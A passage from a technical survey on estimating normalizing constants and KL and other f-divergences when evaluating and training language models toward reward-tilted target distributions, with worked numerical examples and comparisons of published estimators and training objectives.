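The threshold is a guide to the order of magnitude. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to make the constants tight, and reducing the term exp(−t/4) to 0.1 takes 10,000 times as many samples as the threshold. In one of their examples, the proposal is 100 tosses of a fair coin and the target is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The divergence of 8.2 nats suggests about 3,700 samples, but log(p/q) has a standard deviation of 3.9 nats, which blurs the threshold by a factor of nearly 50 in either direction. Calculating from the variance of the weights would instead give about 2.8 million samples, many more than good performance usually requires.

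Sanz-Alonso (2016) gives a shorter argument for the lower limit in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*. Dividing n weights by their sum gives a probability distribution over the n samples. Its KL divergence from equal weights is at most log n, which it reaches when one sample has all the weight. If KL(p||q) is well above log n, the weighted samples cannot represent the target. For the same reason, an estimate of KL(p||q) from 1,000 samples, with Z estimated from the same samples, cannot exceed ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, even if the true value is 50. An estimate near that maximum suggests that the sample is too small.

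The exp(L) rule fails when the proposal fits a small part of the target much worse than the rest. Suppose the texts that hold a tenth of the target's probability are e^10 times too rare under the proposal, which is otherwise accurate. The divergence is only about 0.9 nats, so the rule gives a sample size of two or three. But the proposal produces one of those texts only once in about 220,000 draws, and until then the estimate of Z is 10% too low.

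Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, replace the single number L with a curve that captures such cases. Their coverage function, Cov_t, is the share of the target's probability on texts that the target makes at least t times as likely as the proposal does. The integrated coverage, ICov_M, is the area under this curve from t = 0 to t = M, which equals the target's average of p(x)/q(x) with every ratio above M counted as M. To estimate Z within a relative error of ε, one finds an M large enough that

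ICov_M / M ≤ ε,

and then needs on the order of M/ε samples. Block and Shetty prove that this many are enough and that, in the worst case, no estimator based on the same samples and weights can do with fewer. Their estimator divides the samples into groups, averages the weights in each group and takes the median of the averages, so that one huge weight cannot ruin the result.

If we know only the KL divergence, the number of samples required in the worst case grows like exp(c · KL(p||q)/ε)/ε for some constant c. Because ε divides the divergence inside the exponent, this number grows exponentially in 1/ε when the divergence is fixed. It is this large because it must cover cases like the neglected tenth, where the average divergence is modest but a few ratios are extreme.

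Block and Shetty also show that estimating Z is harder than drawing a sample from the target. In the four-answer example, p(x)/a(x) is at most 2.5. About a dozen draws from the base model are enough to select an answer whose distribution is within roughly 0.01 of the target in total variation distance, while estimating Z with a standard error of 1% takes about 5,600 draws. Estimation takes more draws because it requires an accurate average of all the weights, and sampling requires only one suitable text.

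### Pass/fail conditions

For a pass/fail condition, Z is the base model's pass rate, as Kruszewski and colleagues note. With the base model as the proposal, every weight is 1 or 0, so importance sampling amounts to counting the samples that pass.

Estimating Z by counting the texts that pass requires many samples when few do. In one task, Korbak and colleagues had GPT-2 write texts containing "WikiLeaks", which the base model does about once in 100,000 texts. A sample of 100,000 texts contains one pass on average, but 37% of such samples contain none, which makes the estimate of Z zero and the estimate of log Z minus infinity. A standard error of 10% of Z requires about 100 passes, or about 10 million texts.

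Both theories of sample size are consistent with this count. The ratio p(x)/a(x) is 1/Z for every passing text, so KL(p||a) is exactly log(1/Z), here 11.5 nats, and exp(L) is 100,000, the number of samples at which the first pass can be expected. Integrated coverage also accounts for the desired accuracy ε, giving M = 1/(Zε) and a sample size of about 1/(Zε²), which is 10 million for ε = 0.1.

Published pass rates can be imprecise even for common words. Korbak and colleagues give the frequency of "amazing" as 1 in 10,000, and Go and colleagues give it as 1 in 1,000, although both groups started from the smallest GPT-2. Different text lengths, rounding or an error could explain the discrepancy. A tenfold difference in Z changes log Z by 2.3 nats, which is large compared with the divergences such experiments report.

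Estimating the constant takes far fewer samples with a proposal that passes more often. The models that Kim and colleagues fine-tuned to include "amazing" all had a forward KL below 3 nats. By the exp(L) rule, they need about 20 samples instead of thousands, provided that the proposal doesn't badly undersample any part of the target.

Engineers and climate scientists face the same problem when they estimate the probability of a rare disaster. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) simulate a noisy system with two variables and estimate the probability that it crosses a threshold. They lower the noise until that probability falls from 0.19 to 5 × 10^−203. Direct sampling soon fails because almost none of the 100,000 simulated runs reach the threshold. The classical remedy shifts the proposal toward the most likely way for the event to happen. Li and colleagues prove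 that this method's relative error still grows as the noise shrinks, because the proposal has the wrong shape around that point. If the proposal also matches the local shape, the error shrinks instead. Their methods need gradients and a smooth boundary between passing and failing. Neither is available for text, so the usual substitute for language models is training.

### Effective sample size and its blind spot

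Researchers commonly judge an importance-sampling estimate by its effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It equals n when all n weights are equal and is close to 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest combined. For the four draws A, C, B and A, it is 7²/19, or about 2.6. In large samples, the effective sample size divided by n approaches 1/(1 + χ²(p||q)), which is 64% for the base model in the example and 99% for the well-trained model.

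For weights with infinite variance, Sanz-Alonso suggests a version based on KL divergence, n/exp(KL of the normalized weights from equal weights), which is 3.2 for the same four draws. Both versions measure how unequal the observed weights are, and neither accounts for texts that were never drawn.

Suppose a trained model matches the target's proportions for A, B and C but gives D only one chance in a million. Its probabilities are about 0.357, 0.214, 0.429 and 0.000001. Someone uses this model as its own proposal and draws 10,000 answers. The weight of A is 0.50/0.357 = 1.4, as are the weights of B and C. The weight of D is 0.20/0.000001 = 200,000, but D appears in only about 1% of such runs.

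| | Runs without D (99%) | Runs with one D (1%) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of Z | 1.40 | 21.4 | 1.60 |
| Effective sample size | 10,000 | 1.1 | – |
| Estimated reverse KL (nats) | 0 | 2.73 | 0.13 |

The model has lost an eighth of the target, with a reverse KL of 0.13 nats and a forward KL of 1.35 nats. Yet in nearly every run it appears to match the target perfectly. In those runs the weights are all equal, so the effective sample size is at its maximum, and the estimated reverse KL, which is log Ẑ minus the average log weight, is ln 1.4 − ln 1.4 = 0. The estimate of Z is still unbiased, since 0.99 × 1.4 + 0.01 × 21.4 = 1.6. The one run in a hundred that finds D has an effective sample size close to 1, so an analyst might well discard it as an outlier.

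Variance estimated from the samples has the same problem as effective sample size. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that it is an unsound test of convergence. For any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every proposal and target, by which the test will very probably indicate convergence, even though some pairs need arbitrarily many samples. The proof allows this size to be as large as about 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1, so the result is conceptual rather than practical. But in the coin example, the estimated standard deviation was already misleading at ordinary sample sizes.

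Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a different test, which treats the sample as large enough if the largest weight's share of the sum of all the weights, averaged over repeated runs, is below a threshold such as 0.01. The test detected the lack of convergence in the coin example, and they partly justify it for a class of models from physics. They also give a counterexample in which the proposal picks one of N points uniformly at random, while the target puts half its probability on the last point and spreads the rest almost evenly. Every point but the last has a normalized weight, p/q, of ½. Until the last point is drawn, all the weights are equal, so the sample passes the test even though the estimate is half the true value. The missing answer D has the same effect.

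Training on penalized reward could realistically produce such a loss, since dropping D raises the reverse KL that the training minimizes by only 0.13 nats. Using the base model as a second proposal can reveal the loss. The base model produces D 5% of the time, and 1,000 of its samples would give an estimate of 1.60 with a standard error of 0.04, clearly different from 1.40. A running average over checkpoints would only reduce the error. If half the samples came from the base model and half from the final model, the average would usually be near 1.5.

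A better method treats the two halves as one sample from a mixture and computes every weight as P(x) divided by the average of the two models' probabilities. D then has a weight of 8 instead of 200,000 and appears in about one draw in 40. No weight can be more than twice its value under the base model alone. The mixture needs slightly fewer samples than the base model for the same precision, and it still covers any outputs that training has removed.

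The estimate can still miss high-reward texts that the base model also rarely produces. With β = 0.1, a reward of 1.2 multiplies a text's base-model probability by about 160,000, so a text that the base model writes once in a million tries can still account for a tenth of Z in the example. If no proposal has produced such a text, no statistic computed from the importance weights can rule out that one exists, so a later section covers methods that bound log Z from above and below.

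### Training tolerates a rough estimate

Many training methods need Z too, but an error matters less there than in measurement. Training on penalized reward does not use Z at all. The gradient of the forward KL with respect to the model's parameters is

−(1/Z) E_π[(P(x)/π(x)) ∇log π(x)],

so an error in Z makes each step too long or too short but leaves its average direction unchanged. Kruszewski and colleagues train with a family of divergences that runs from forward KL, at α = 0, to reverse KL, at α = 1. Each sample's score depends on (p(x)/π(x)) raised to the power 1 − α. If the estimate of Z is half the true value, this quantity is 2 times too large at α = 0, 1.41 times at α = 0.5 and only 1.07 times at α = 0.9.

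The error is sometimes harmful. Kruszewski and colleagues cap very large scores, and a wrong Z changes which samples reach the cap. When each prompt has its own estimate, prompts with an underestimated Z also get too much influence over training. Total variation distance is more sensitive to the error. In the version that Go and colleagues use, every text's score has the same size, and its sign depends only on whether the model gives the text more or less probability than the target does. When the two probabilities are close, a wrong Z reverses the sign, and training moves the text's probability in the wrong direction.

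Kruszewski and colleagues considered estimating Z from 4 samples drawn during training and from 128 computed in advance. If all the samples came from the base model and its pass rate on a problem were 30%, four samples would contain no correct answer 24% of the time, and the standard error of the estimate would be 76% of the true value. With 128 samples, the standard error would be 14%. At a pass rate of 1%, four samples would contain no correct answer 96% of the time, and 128 would contain none 28% of the time. An estimate of zero is useless for training as well, because the formula for the target divides by Z.

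In a measurement, the error in log Z goes directly into the result. Estimating Z at half its true value lowers the estimated reverse KL by 0.69 nats, more than three times the base model's distance from the target in the four-answer example. Later training steps can also correct earlier errors as the estimates improve, but an error in a published divergence remains.

### Rewards with a known normalizing constant

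Changing the reward can also remove the need to estimate Z. Much like InfAlign, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), a 2025 training method, replaces each answer's reward with its quantile, the share of base-model answers that score no higher. If there are no ties, Z has the closed form given earlier for uniform rewards and is the same for every prompt. With β = 0.1, log Z is 7.70.

With Z known, training becomes an ordinary regression. At the target, log[π(x)/a(x)] equals the quantile divided by β, minus log Z, for every text. QRPO adjusts the model to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. It can do this one answer at a time, whereas other methods compare pairs of answers to make Z cancel. QRPO still has to estimate the quantiles from a sample of base-model answers, but a quantile always lies between 0 and 1, so no rare answer can distort the estimate the way a huge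 weight can.

But as with InfAlign, the exact Z belongs to a different target. The formula also fails when answers have the same reward, as almost all do under pass/fail rewards. In the four-answer example, the quantile is 0.8 for A and B and 1 for C and D. With β = 1, the closed form gives a Z of 1.72, but the true value for these quantiles is 2.32. The new target gives C and D a combined probability of 0.23 instead of 0.50, so a model that matched it perfectly would still have a reverse KL of 0.15 nats from the original target.

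## Reverse KL: testing the model's own samples

Samples from the trained model are enough to measure the reverse KL, given an estimate of log Z. Even without log Z, samples from two models with the same target are enough to compare them. The main weakness is that the samples reveal little about what the model leaves out.

### The procedure

1. Draw n texts from the trained model π.
2. Score each text as log π(x) − log a(x) − r(x)/β.
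3. Average the scores and add log Z.

The score equals log π(x) − log P(x), so its average over the model's samples estimates KL(π||p). *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to evaluate fine-tuned models.

The well-trained model from the previous section gives A, B, C and D the probabilities 0.35, 0.20, 0.34 and 0.11. Their scores are −0.357, −0.405, −0.568 and −0.598, which average −0.465 over the model's samples. Adding ln 1.6, or 0.470, gives a reverse KL of 0.005 nats. The lopsided model's average score is 0.308, and adding 0.470 gives the 0.778 nats found earlier.

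The samples must come from the distribution whose probabilities appear in the score. Sampling at a lower temperature or from an earlier checkpoint breaks this rule. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a common estimator no longer estimates either KL divergence when applied to tokens from any other source. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, describe a related problem in open-source training libraries, whose code for PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, estimates drift with the probabilities of a slightly outdated model. On average, this estimate is too low by the divergence of the current model from the outdated one.

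### Comparing models without Z

If two models have the same target, log Z cancels when one reverse KL is subtracted from the other:

KL(π₁||p) − KL(π₂||p) = [J(π₂) − J(π₁)]/β.

The lopsided model is therefore 0.308 + 0.465 = 0.773 nats further from the target than the well-trained one, whatever Z is. For this reason, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) recommends penalized reward as a metric for comparing training methods.

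The difference does not show whether either model is close to the target. With the true log Z of 0.470, the lopsided model's reverse KL is about 150 times the other's. If log Z were 1.470, the two values would be 1.778 and 1.005, a ratio of less than two.

Zhao and colleagues compared six methods of making a small story-writing model produce toxic stories. Their target multiplied each story's probability under the base model by a classifier's probability that the story was toxic. PPO had the lowest reverse KL, 0.98 nats, followed by a method that trains on forward KL, at 1.09. An error in log Z would shift both values equally, leaving the 0.11-nat gap unchanged.

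Models have the same target only if the prompt, base model, reward and β are all the same. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10*, part of a course on training language models, that early work adjusted β during training to keep drift near a chosen level. Two such runs can end with different values of β. Several recipes from 2026 omit the penalty, so they have no β. To compare such models, an evaluator has to choose one β for all of them, and the choice can reverse the ranking. In the four-answer example at β = 1, the base model is 0.19 nats from the target, while a model that answers only C and D, in the ratio three to one, is 0.69 nats from it. At β = 0.5, the base model is 0.83 nats from the target and the other model is 0.22 nats from it.

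Errors in log Z matter most for models close to the target. An error of 0.1 changes the lopsided model's reverse KL by 13%, but the same error is about 20 times the well-trained model's true value of 0.005. Underestimating Z by 1% turns that 0.005 into −0.005. A clearly negative estimate is a warning, since a true divergence cannot be negative. If Z is estimated from the same samples as the scores, the estimate can never be negative and this warning is lost, because the logarithm of the average weight is never below the average of the log weights.

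### Noise and the choice of estimator

Most work on reducing noise is about the drift, KL(π||a), because training uses it. The plain Monte Carlo estimator averages log[π(x)/a(x)] over the model's samples. It is unbiased, but individual values can be negative, and when the two models are close, the positive and negative values nearly cancel.

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares this estimator, k1, with two alternatives. Write ρ for a(x)/π(x). Schulman tested the three on pairs of bell curves, with these results:

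| Estimator | Value for each sample | Bias, true KL 0.005 | Standard deviation, true KL 0.005 | Bias, true KL 0.5 | Standard deviation, true KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log ρ | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | ½(log ρ)² | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | ρ − 1 − log ρ | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

Biases and standard deviations are given as multiples of the true KL. The k2 estimator is never negative and is nearly unbiased when the distributions are close, but it overestimates by 25% in the second test. The k3 estimator adds ρ − 1 to k1. This term averages zero over the model's samples and tends to be low when k1 is high, so it cancels much of the noise in k1. k3 is also never negative, because log ρ is at most ρ − 1.

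The correction can backfire when ρ is occasionally huge, as it is for a text that the base model often writes and the trained model almost never does. Amini and colleagues tested this on a GPT-2 model of movie reviews, which they had fine-tuned for positive sentiment by direct preference optimization. They took 512 prompts of two to eight tokens, drew 4,000 continuations of each from the fine-tuned model, and estimated its drift in several ways. With one continuation per estimate, the averages and standard deviations were:

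| Estimator | Drift in nats |
|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo (k1) | 6.76 ± 0.16 |
| k3, applied to whole texts | 6.28 ± 2.54 |
| Same correction, with a tuned coefficient | 6.76 ± 0.16 |
| Rao–Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 |

Amini and colleagues attribute k3's low average to numerical instability, though undersampling could also explain it. The correction ρ − 1 should average zero but averaged −0.48, so ρ averaged about 0.52 instead of 1. This would happen if the samples missed texts that hold about half of the base model's probability.

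These figures do not rule out the commonly used version of k3, which training libraries compute for each token and sum. If ρ is 1.1 for every token of a 500-token text, the token-level values sum to 2.3, but the whole-text ratio is 1.1^500, or about 5 × 10^20.

The Rao–Blackwellized estimator, which Amini and colleagues propose, replaces part of the sampling with an exact sum. At each position in a sampled text, it computes the KL divergence between the two models' distributions for the next token,

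Σ π(v|prefix) log[π(v|prefix)/a(v|prefix)],

where v runs over the whole vocabulary and the prefix is the text so far. It adds these values over the positions and averages the totals over the samples. The prefixes are still random, but the choice of each next token no longer adds noise. Amini and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased, never negative and, if the variances are finite, at least as precise as plain Monte Carlo. In their experiment it cut the variance by roughly half, so one sample was worth about two. The models already compute the next-token probabilities, and *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025), which uses the estimator in training, describes the extra cost as negligible.

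A better estimate of drift can nevertheless give a worse estimate of distance from the target. Near the target, texts with high rewards also have high values of log[π(x)/a(x)], so their fluctuations cancel when one subtracts r(x)/β. At the target itself, every text scores exactly −log Z. Smoothing the drift and leaving the reward as it is removes this cancellation. If each answer in the four-answer example is a single token, the standard deviations for one sample are as follows:

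| Model and estimator | Drift alone | Reverse KL from the target, Z known |
|---|---|---|
| Well-trained model, k1 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Well-trained model, k3 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| Well-trained model, Rao–Blackwellized | 0 | 0.69 |
| Lopsided model, k1 | 1.25 | 0.92 |
| Lopsided model, k3 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Lopsided model, Rao–Blackwellized | 0 | 0.69 |

For a model close to its target, the plain score is by far the best choice, provided the reward and log-probabilities come from the same texts. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator helps with the lopsided model, where the reward and log-probability terms cancel less. Even with the plain score, small distances are hard to measure precisely relative to their size. Reaching a standard error of 10% of the distance takes about 38,000 samples for the well-trained model and about 140 for the lopsided one.

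### An accurate value can give a wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the drift, and an unbiased estimate of the drift does not automatically provide one. If f(x) is the estimator's value for a text, the gradient of its average is

∇E_π[f(x)] = E_π[∇f(x)] + E_π[f(x) ∇log π(x)].

The first term comes from changes in the estimator's value for each text, and the second from changes in which texts the model writes. Adding the estimator to the training loss gives only the first term, while subtracting it from the reward gives only the second.

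Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested both placements for k1 and k3. For k1, the first term averages zero, so placing it in the reward gives the right gradient, while placing it in the loss adds noise but no penalty on average. For k3, either placement alone gives a biased gradient. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with these results:

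| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | Gradient of a token-level forward KL | Stable |

GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, uses the last combination. With β = 0.05, Qwen models trained with k1 in the reward scored 6.21% higher in relative terms on two mathematics tests and 19.06% higher on three college science tests. Llama also did better with k1 in the reward, but it gained more in mathematics (15.94%) than in science (3.65%). The results favor the correct gradient, but they don't show that it mainly helps on unfamiliar subjects.

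Those scores measure accuracy on tests, but the biased gradient also changes which distribution is optimal. If each answer is a single token, using k3 in the loss replaces the drift penalty with KL(a||π). In the four-answer example with β = 1, the new optimum gives C and D a total probability of 0.544 instead of 0.50, and its reverse KL from the target is only 0.004 nats. With β = 0.1, the new optimum gives A and B 5.7%, where the target gives them about four in a million, and more training would not remove the resulting reverse KL of 0.49 nats.

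Amini and colleagues also derive a Rao–Blackwellized estimator for the gradient. They trained 18 sentiment models with it and 18 with the plain gradient estimator, varying β from 0.01 to 0.1. Models trained with the new estimator made up 76% of the models on the combined reward–drift frontier, and 95% of those with drift below 5 nats. This is evidence that the gradient estimator makes training less noisy, separate from the evidence that the Rao–Blackwellized drift estimator is more precise.

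### Forbidden texts and missing texts

A finite sample may not reveal that a model's reverse KL from a pass/fail target is infinite. A model that fails once in 10,000 texts has a 90% chance of passing on all 1,000 samples, in which case the estimate is finite.

Discarding failing samples and reporting the pass rate separately, as mentioned earlier, requires a correction. Suppose only C and D pass, so Z is 0.20. Every passing answer from the base model scores zero, and adding log Z gives −1.61 nats. The result is negative because the passing answers still have their original probabilities, which sum to only 0.20. Dividing these probabilities by the pass rate adds 1.61 to the score and gives the correct value of zero, since the base model's passing answers already follow the target distribution. A graded target, such as the toxicity classifier's probability, avoids the infinity as long as no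 text receives a probability of exactly zero.

Missing texts have the opposite effect, because the reverse KL penalizes them only lightly. Suppose that a model drops texts holding a share m of the target's probability and keeps the rest in the right proportions. The chain rule for KL divergence, which *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) applies to classes of responses, splits the total into a divergence between classes and an average divergence within them. Take the kept texts as one class and the dropped texts as the other. The model puts all its probability on the first class, where the target puts 1 − m, and matches the target within that class. The total is therefore

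KL(π||p) = −log(1 − m).

Dropping a tenth of the target's probability mass adds 0.11 nats to the reverse KL, dropping half adds 0.69, and dropping 99% adds only 4.6. You can't detect the missing mass from the model's samples alone, as with the earlier model that almost never answers D.

### Texts of different lengths

The chain rule also applies token by token, so small errors accumulate over a text. An average divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 0.1 nats over 10 tokens and 5 nats over 500. At 500 tokens, the model has a larger reverse KL than one that has dropped 99% of its target but is otherwise perfect. Reverse KL also depends on the task. When Zhao and colleagues had models write 15 tokens to precede a given continuation, the average reverse KL ranged from 13 to 61 nats, far above the 1 to 3 nats for toxic stories.

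Dividing by length makes small, steady errors easier to compare, but the two ways of doing it give different results. Suppose half of a model's samples have 10 tokens and a score of 1 nat (including log Z), while the other half have 1,000 tokens and a score of 10 nats. Dividing the average score by the average length gives 0.011 nats per token. Dividing each score by its own length and then averaging gives 0.055, because short samples count as much as long ones. Only the first figure gives the reverse KL when multiplied by the average length.

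Per-token figures are poorly suited to measuring missing texts, because the reverse KL from missing texts does not grow with length. If a model misses half of the target's probability but otherwise matches it, the total is 0.69 nats whether the answers have 10 tokens or 1,000, but the per-token figure falls from 0.069 to 0.0007. An evaluator comparing answers of different lengths therefore needs both the total and the per-token figure.

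## Forward KL and other divergences: testing what the model misses

Forward KL, KL(p||π), becomes large when the trained model assigns very low probability to texts that the target produces. It is an average over samples from the target, which are impractical to draw for most targets. The usual workaround is to draw texts from a proposal distribution and weight them, as in the estimate of Z. This can only detect missing texts if the proposal produces them, so the trained model is a poor proposal for finding what it leaves out.

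### Reweighting samples from a proposal

Writing p(x) as P(x)/Z, then multiplying and dividing by q(x), turns the average over the target into an average over the proposal:

KL(p||π) = (1/Z) E_q[(P(x)/q(x)) log(P(x)/π(x))] − log Z.

The lopsided model gives A, B, C and D the probabilities 0.05, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.45. With only four answers, we can calculate the forward KL by direct summation. The terms are 0.573, −0.164, 0.756 and −0.160, so the forward KL is 1.00 nats, compared with a reverse KL of 0.78. The positive terms come from A and C, which have 69% of the target's probability but only 10% of the model's.

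Suppose four draws from the base model give A, C, B and A, with weights 1, 4, 1 and 1. For this model, log(P(x)/π(x)) is 2.30 for A, 2.48 for C and −0.41 for B, and the weighted average over the four draws is 2.02. Subtracting the logarithm of the estimated Z, ln 1.75, gives an estimate of 1.46 nats. Four draws are too few for a good estimate, and C alone has four sevenths of the total weight.

Korbak and colleagues build this calculation into the training loop described earlier, using the same texts to train the model and measure its progress. The program updates its running estimate of Z after each batch of 512 texts from the proposal. To estimate the trained model's forward KL, it then multiplies each text's log(P(x)/π(x)) by the text's weight, averages the products, divides by the running Z and subtracts log Z. The same calculation with log(P(x)/q(x)) estimates the proposal's forward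 KL. If the trained model's forward KL is lower, that model becomes the new proposal.

This comparison gives some protection against a model that drops part of the target. While the base model is the proposal, 5% of draws are still D. The earlier model that almost never answers D would therefore have a forward KL of 1.35 nats, compared with 0.22 for the base model, and would not replace it as the proposal. The protection fails when the base model also almost never produces the missing texts.

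Dividing by the running Z can add noise. With the lopsided model as its own proposal and batches of 512, the standard error of the forward KL is about 0.01 nats when Z comes from the same batch, but 0.22 nats when Z comes from a long running average and is practically exact. A batch with too many As and Cs inflates both the weighted sum and its own estimate of Z, so most of the error cancels when Z comes from that batch. The running average hardly changes, so it can't cancel the error.

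### Checking published values against pass rates

With a pass/fail target, the pass rate sets a floor under the forward KL. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, prove that the forward KL from a model's own passing texts to the model as a whole is −log of its pass rate. When the target comes from a different base model, the chain rule adds a second term:

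KL(p||π) = −log(pass rate of π) + KL(p||π⁺),

where π⁺ is the trained model conditioned on passing. The first term measures failures, and the second measures how well the passing texts match the target's mix. The second term is never negative, so a model that passes 68% of the time has a forward KL of at least 0.39 nats.

One entry in the results table of Korbak and colleagues violates this floor. It gives a forward KL of 0.00 for a model that they trained with penalized reward to write "WikiLeaks", and whose pass rate was 68%. One possible cause is a batch whose weights added up to more than the running Z implied, which can push the estimate to zero or below. The table also gives 8.54 nats for the base model on the same task, which is too low. The correct value is log(1/Z), or 11.5 nats, as calculated earlier. One appearance of "WikiLeaks" in 5,120 texts would give 8.54.

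The estimates pass the check for more common conditions. The base model used a word from a list of political terms in 7% of its texts, which implies a forward KL of 2.66 nats, close to the 2.65 in the table. A model trained on reward alone always used a listed word, but its forward KL was 264 nats. With a drift penalty, the model still always used a listed word, and its forward KL was 8.46 nats. By this measure, both models were further from the target than the base model. A model trained on forward KL used a listed word in only 49% of its texts but was the closest to the target, at 2.01 nats.

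### The family of f-divergences

Forward KL, reverse KL and total variation distance all belong to one family. Choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The corresponding f-divergence is

D_f(π||p) = E_p[f(π(x)/p(x))],

plus a term for texts that the target forbids, which is the model's total probability on those texts times the slope of f for very large arguments. Another member is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, m = (π + p)/2, and takes the mean of KL(π||m) and KL(p||m). It runs from 0 to ln 2, or 0.69. (Go and colleagues use a version twice as large.)

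| Divergence | f(t), where t = π(x)/p(x) | f(0) | Slope for large t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log t | infinite | 0 |
| Reverse KL | t log t | 0 | infinite |
| Total variation | ½ abs(1 − t) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ [t log(2t/(t + 1)) + log(2/(t + 1))] | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The f(0) column shows how much each unit of target probability that the model never produces adds to the divergence, and the last column shows how much each unit of model probability on forbidden texts adds. Total variation and Jensen–Shannon stay finite when one of the KL divergences is infinite.

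To estimate any divergence in the family, one draws texts from q, multiplies f(π(x)/p(x)) by the importance weight p(x)/q(x) for each text, and averages the results. For total variation, this simplifies to half the average absolute difference between π(x)/q(x) and P(x)/(Z q(x)). Korbak and colleagues also track this quantity.

The four measures can rank the same models differently:

| Model | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon |
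|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.193 | 0.223 | 0.300 | 0.051 |
| Well-trained model | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.001 |
| Lopsided model | 0.778 | 1.004 | 0.588 | 0.200 |
| Model that almost never answers D | 0.134 | 1.350 | 0.125 | 0.045 |

Forward KL puts the last model furthest from the target, even though that model's other three answers are in the same proportions as in the target. The other measures all put it closer to the target than the base model is.

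### What the model's own samples can show

Go and colleagues point out that adding c(t − 1) to f, for any constant c, leaves the divergence unchanged, because both distributions sum to 1. Choosing c so that f(0) = 0 removes texts that the model never produces from the sum. The model's own samples are then enough to estimate the divergence, provided that an accurate value of Z is available from elsewhere.

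For total variation, the new formula is the model's average of 1 − p(x)/π(x), with negative values counted as zero. In the model that almost never answers D, the ratio p(x)/π(x) is 0.875 for A, B and C, so samples of these answers give a total variation of 0.125, which is correct. We can detect the loss of D from them because the model gives A, B and C more often than the target does.

This does not work for forward KL, because f(0) is infinite and no constant can cancel it. With the true Z and the same samples of A, B and C, the weighted formula gives −0.18 nats, although a divergence cannot be negative. The true value is 1.35 nats. Forward KL depends on exactly how rare D is under the model, and samples without D carry no information about that.

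If Z is also estimated from the model's samples, all four estimates are zero in the 99% of runs that miss D, as the reverse KL was earlier. In runs that draw D once, D's weight makes up 93% of the total, and the estimated forward KL is 8.4 nats. Over many runs, including those that miss D, the estimate averages about 0.08 nats, so averaging repeated measurements does not fix the error.

### Four training divergences, each judged by all four

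Go and colleagues (2023) used these estimates to study whether the choice of training divergence matters. They trained copies of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters toward the same target, using forward KL, reverse KL, total variation or Jensen–Shannon, and then measured every copy on all four. Most texts were no longer than 40 tokens.

In the first task, the reward was the logarithm of a classifier's probability that the text had positive sentiment, and β was 0.1. This target multiplies a text's base-model probability by the tenth power of the classifier's probability, so a rating of 0.5 multiplies it by about a thousandth, while a rating of 1 leaves it unchanged. Training on reverse KL, which is the same as training on penalized reward, gave the highest classifier scores and by far the lowest reverse KL. But it did not reduce the other three divergences, and the model moved far from the base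 model. Training on any of the other three reduced all four, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall.

The model trained on reverse KL also had lower entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are. Its entropy was 151, compared with 158 to 159 for the other three models. The standard deviations were 8 to 10, so this difference alone is weak evidence. A score for overlap between samples gives stronger evidence. It was 0.70 for reverse KL and 0.62 to 0.65 for the others, with standard deviations of 0.01. Go and colleagues conclude that reverse KL captured only a subset of the target.

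The second set of tasks required a text to contain a particular word. The base model uses the most common of the four words, "amazing", in about 1 text in 1,000, and the rarest, "Wikileaks", in about 8 in a million. Each word had a pass/fail target and a graded one, and reverse KL could be used only with the graded one. All the training divergences brought the models closer to the target on every measure. Training with forward KL gave the worst results, even when forward KL was the measure. The average pass rates were 45% for forward KL, 60% for both reverse KL and total variation, and 66% for Jensen–Shannon.

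Training with forward KL also gave the lowest pass rates, which do not depend on importance weights, so measurement error alone probably does not explain its poor result. Such error is possible because an estimated forward KL can miss whatever a model has dropped, making narrower models look closer to the target than they are. Go and colleagues found no significant difference in diversity between the models on these tasks. They also chose the training settings to suit forward KL and used the same settings for the other divergences, which should have favored forward KL.

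The same methods work when the goal is a proportion across many texts. The target still reweights the base model exponentially, but with coefficients chosen to produce the desired proportions. One task required half of the generated biographies to contain more female than male pronouns, and all of them to mention science. Reverse KL gave the best results there, apparently with some loss of diversity. Another task aimed to make text about Muslims as favorable as text about Christians, and total variation did poorly on it. Jensen–Shannon again gave better results than forward KL for summarizing news without introducing new names and for writing Python functions that compile.

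Across the tasks, one or a few training divergences tended to be best on every measure for a given target, so a model trained on one divergence was usually not the best on that divergence. Go and colleagues recommend Jensen–Shannon as a default because no other divergence beat it on both reward and diversity at once. They repeated the comparison on the sentiment task with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models got higher rewards, but the training divergences ranked in largely the same order.

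### Noise in the training signal

To explain why forward KL does badly as a training objective, Go and colleagues look at how strongly each sample changes the model. They prove that the gradient of any f-divergence is

∇D_f(π||p) = E_π[f′(π(x)/p(x)) ∇log π(x)].

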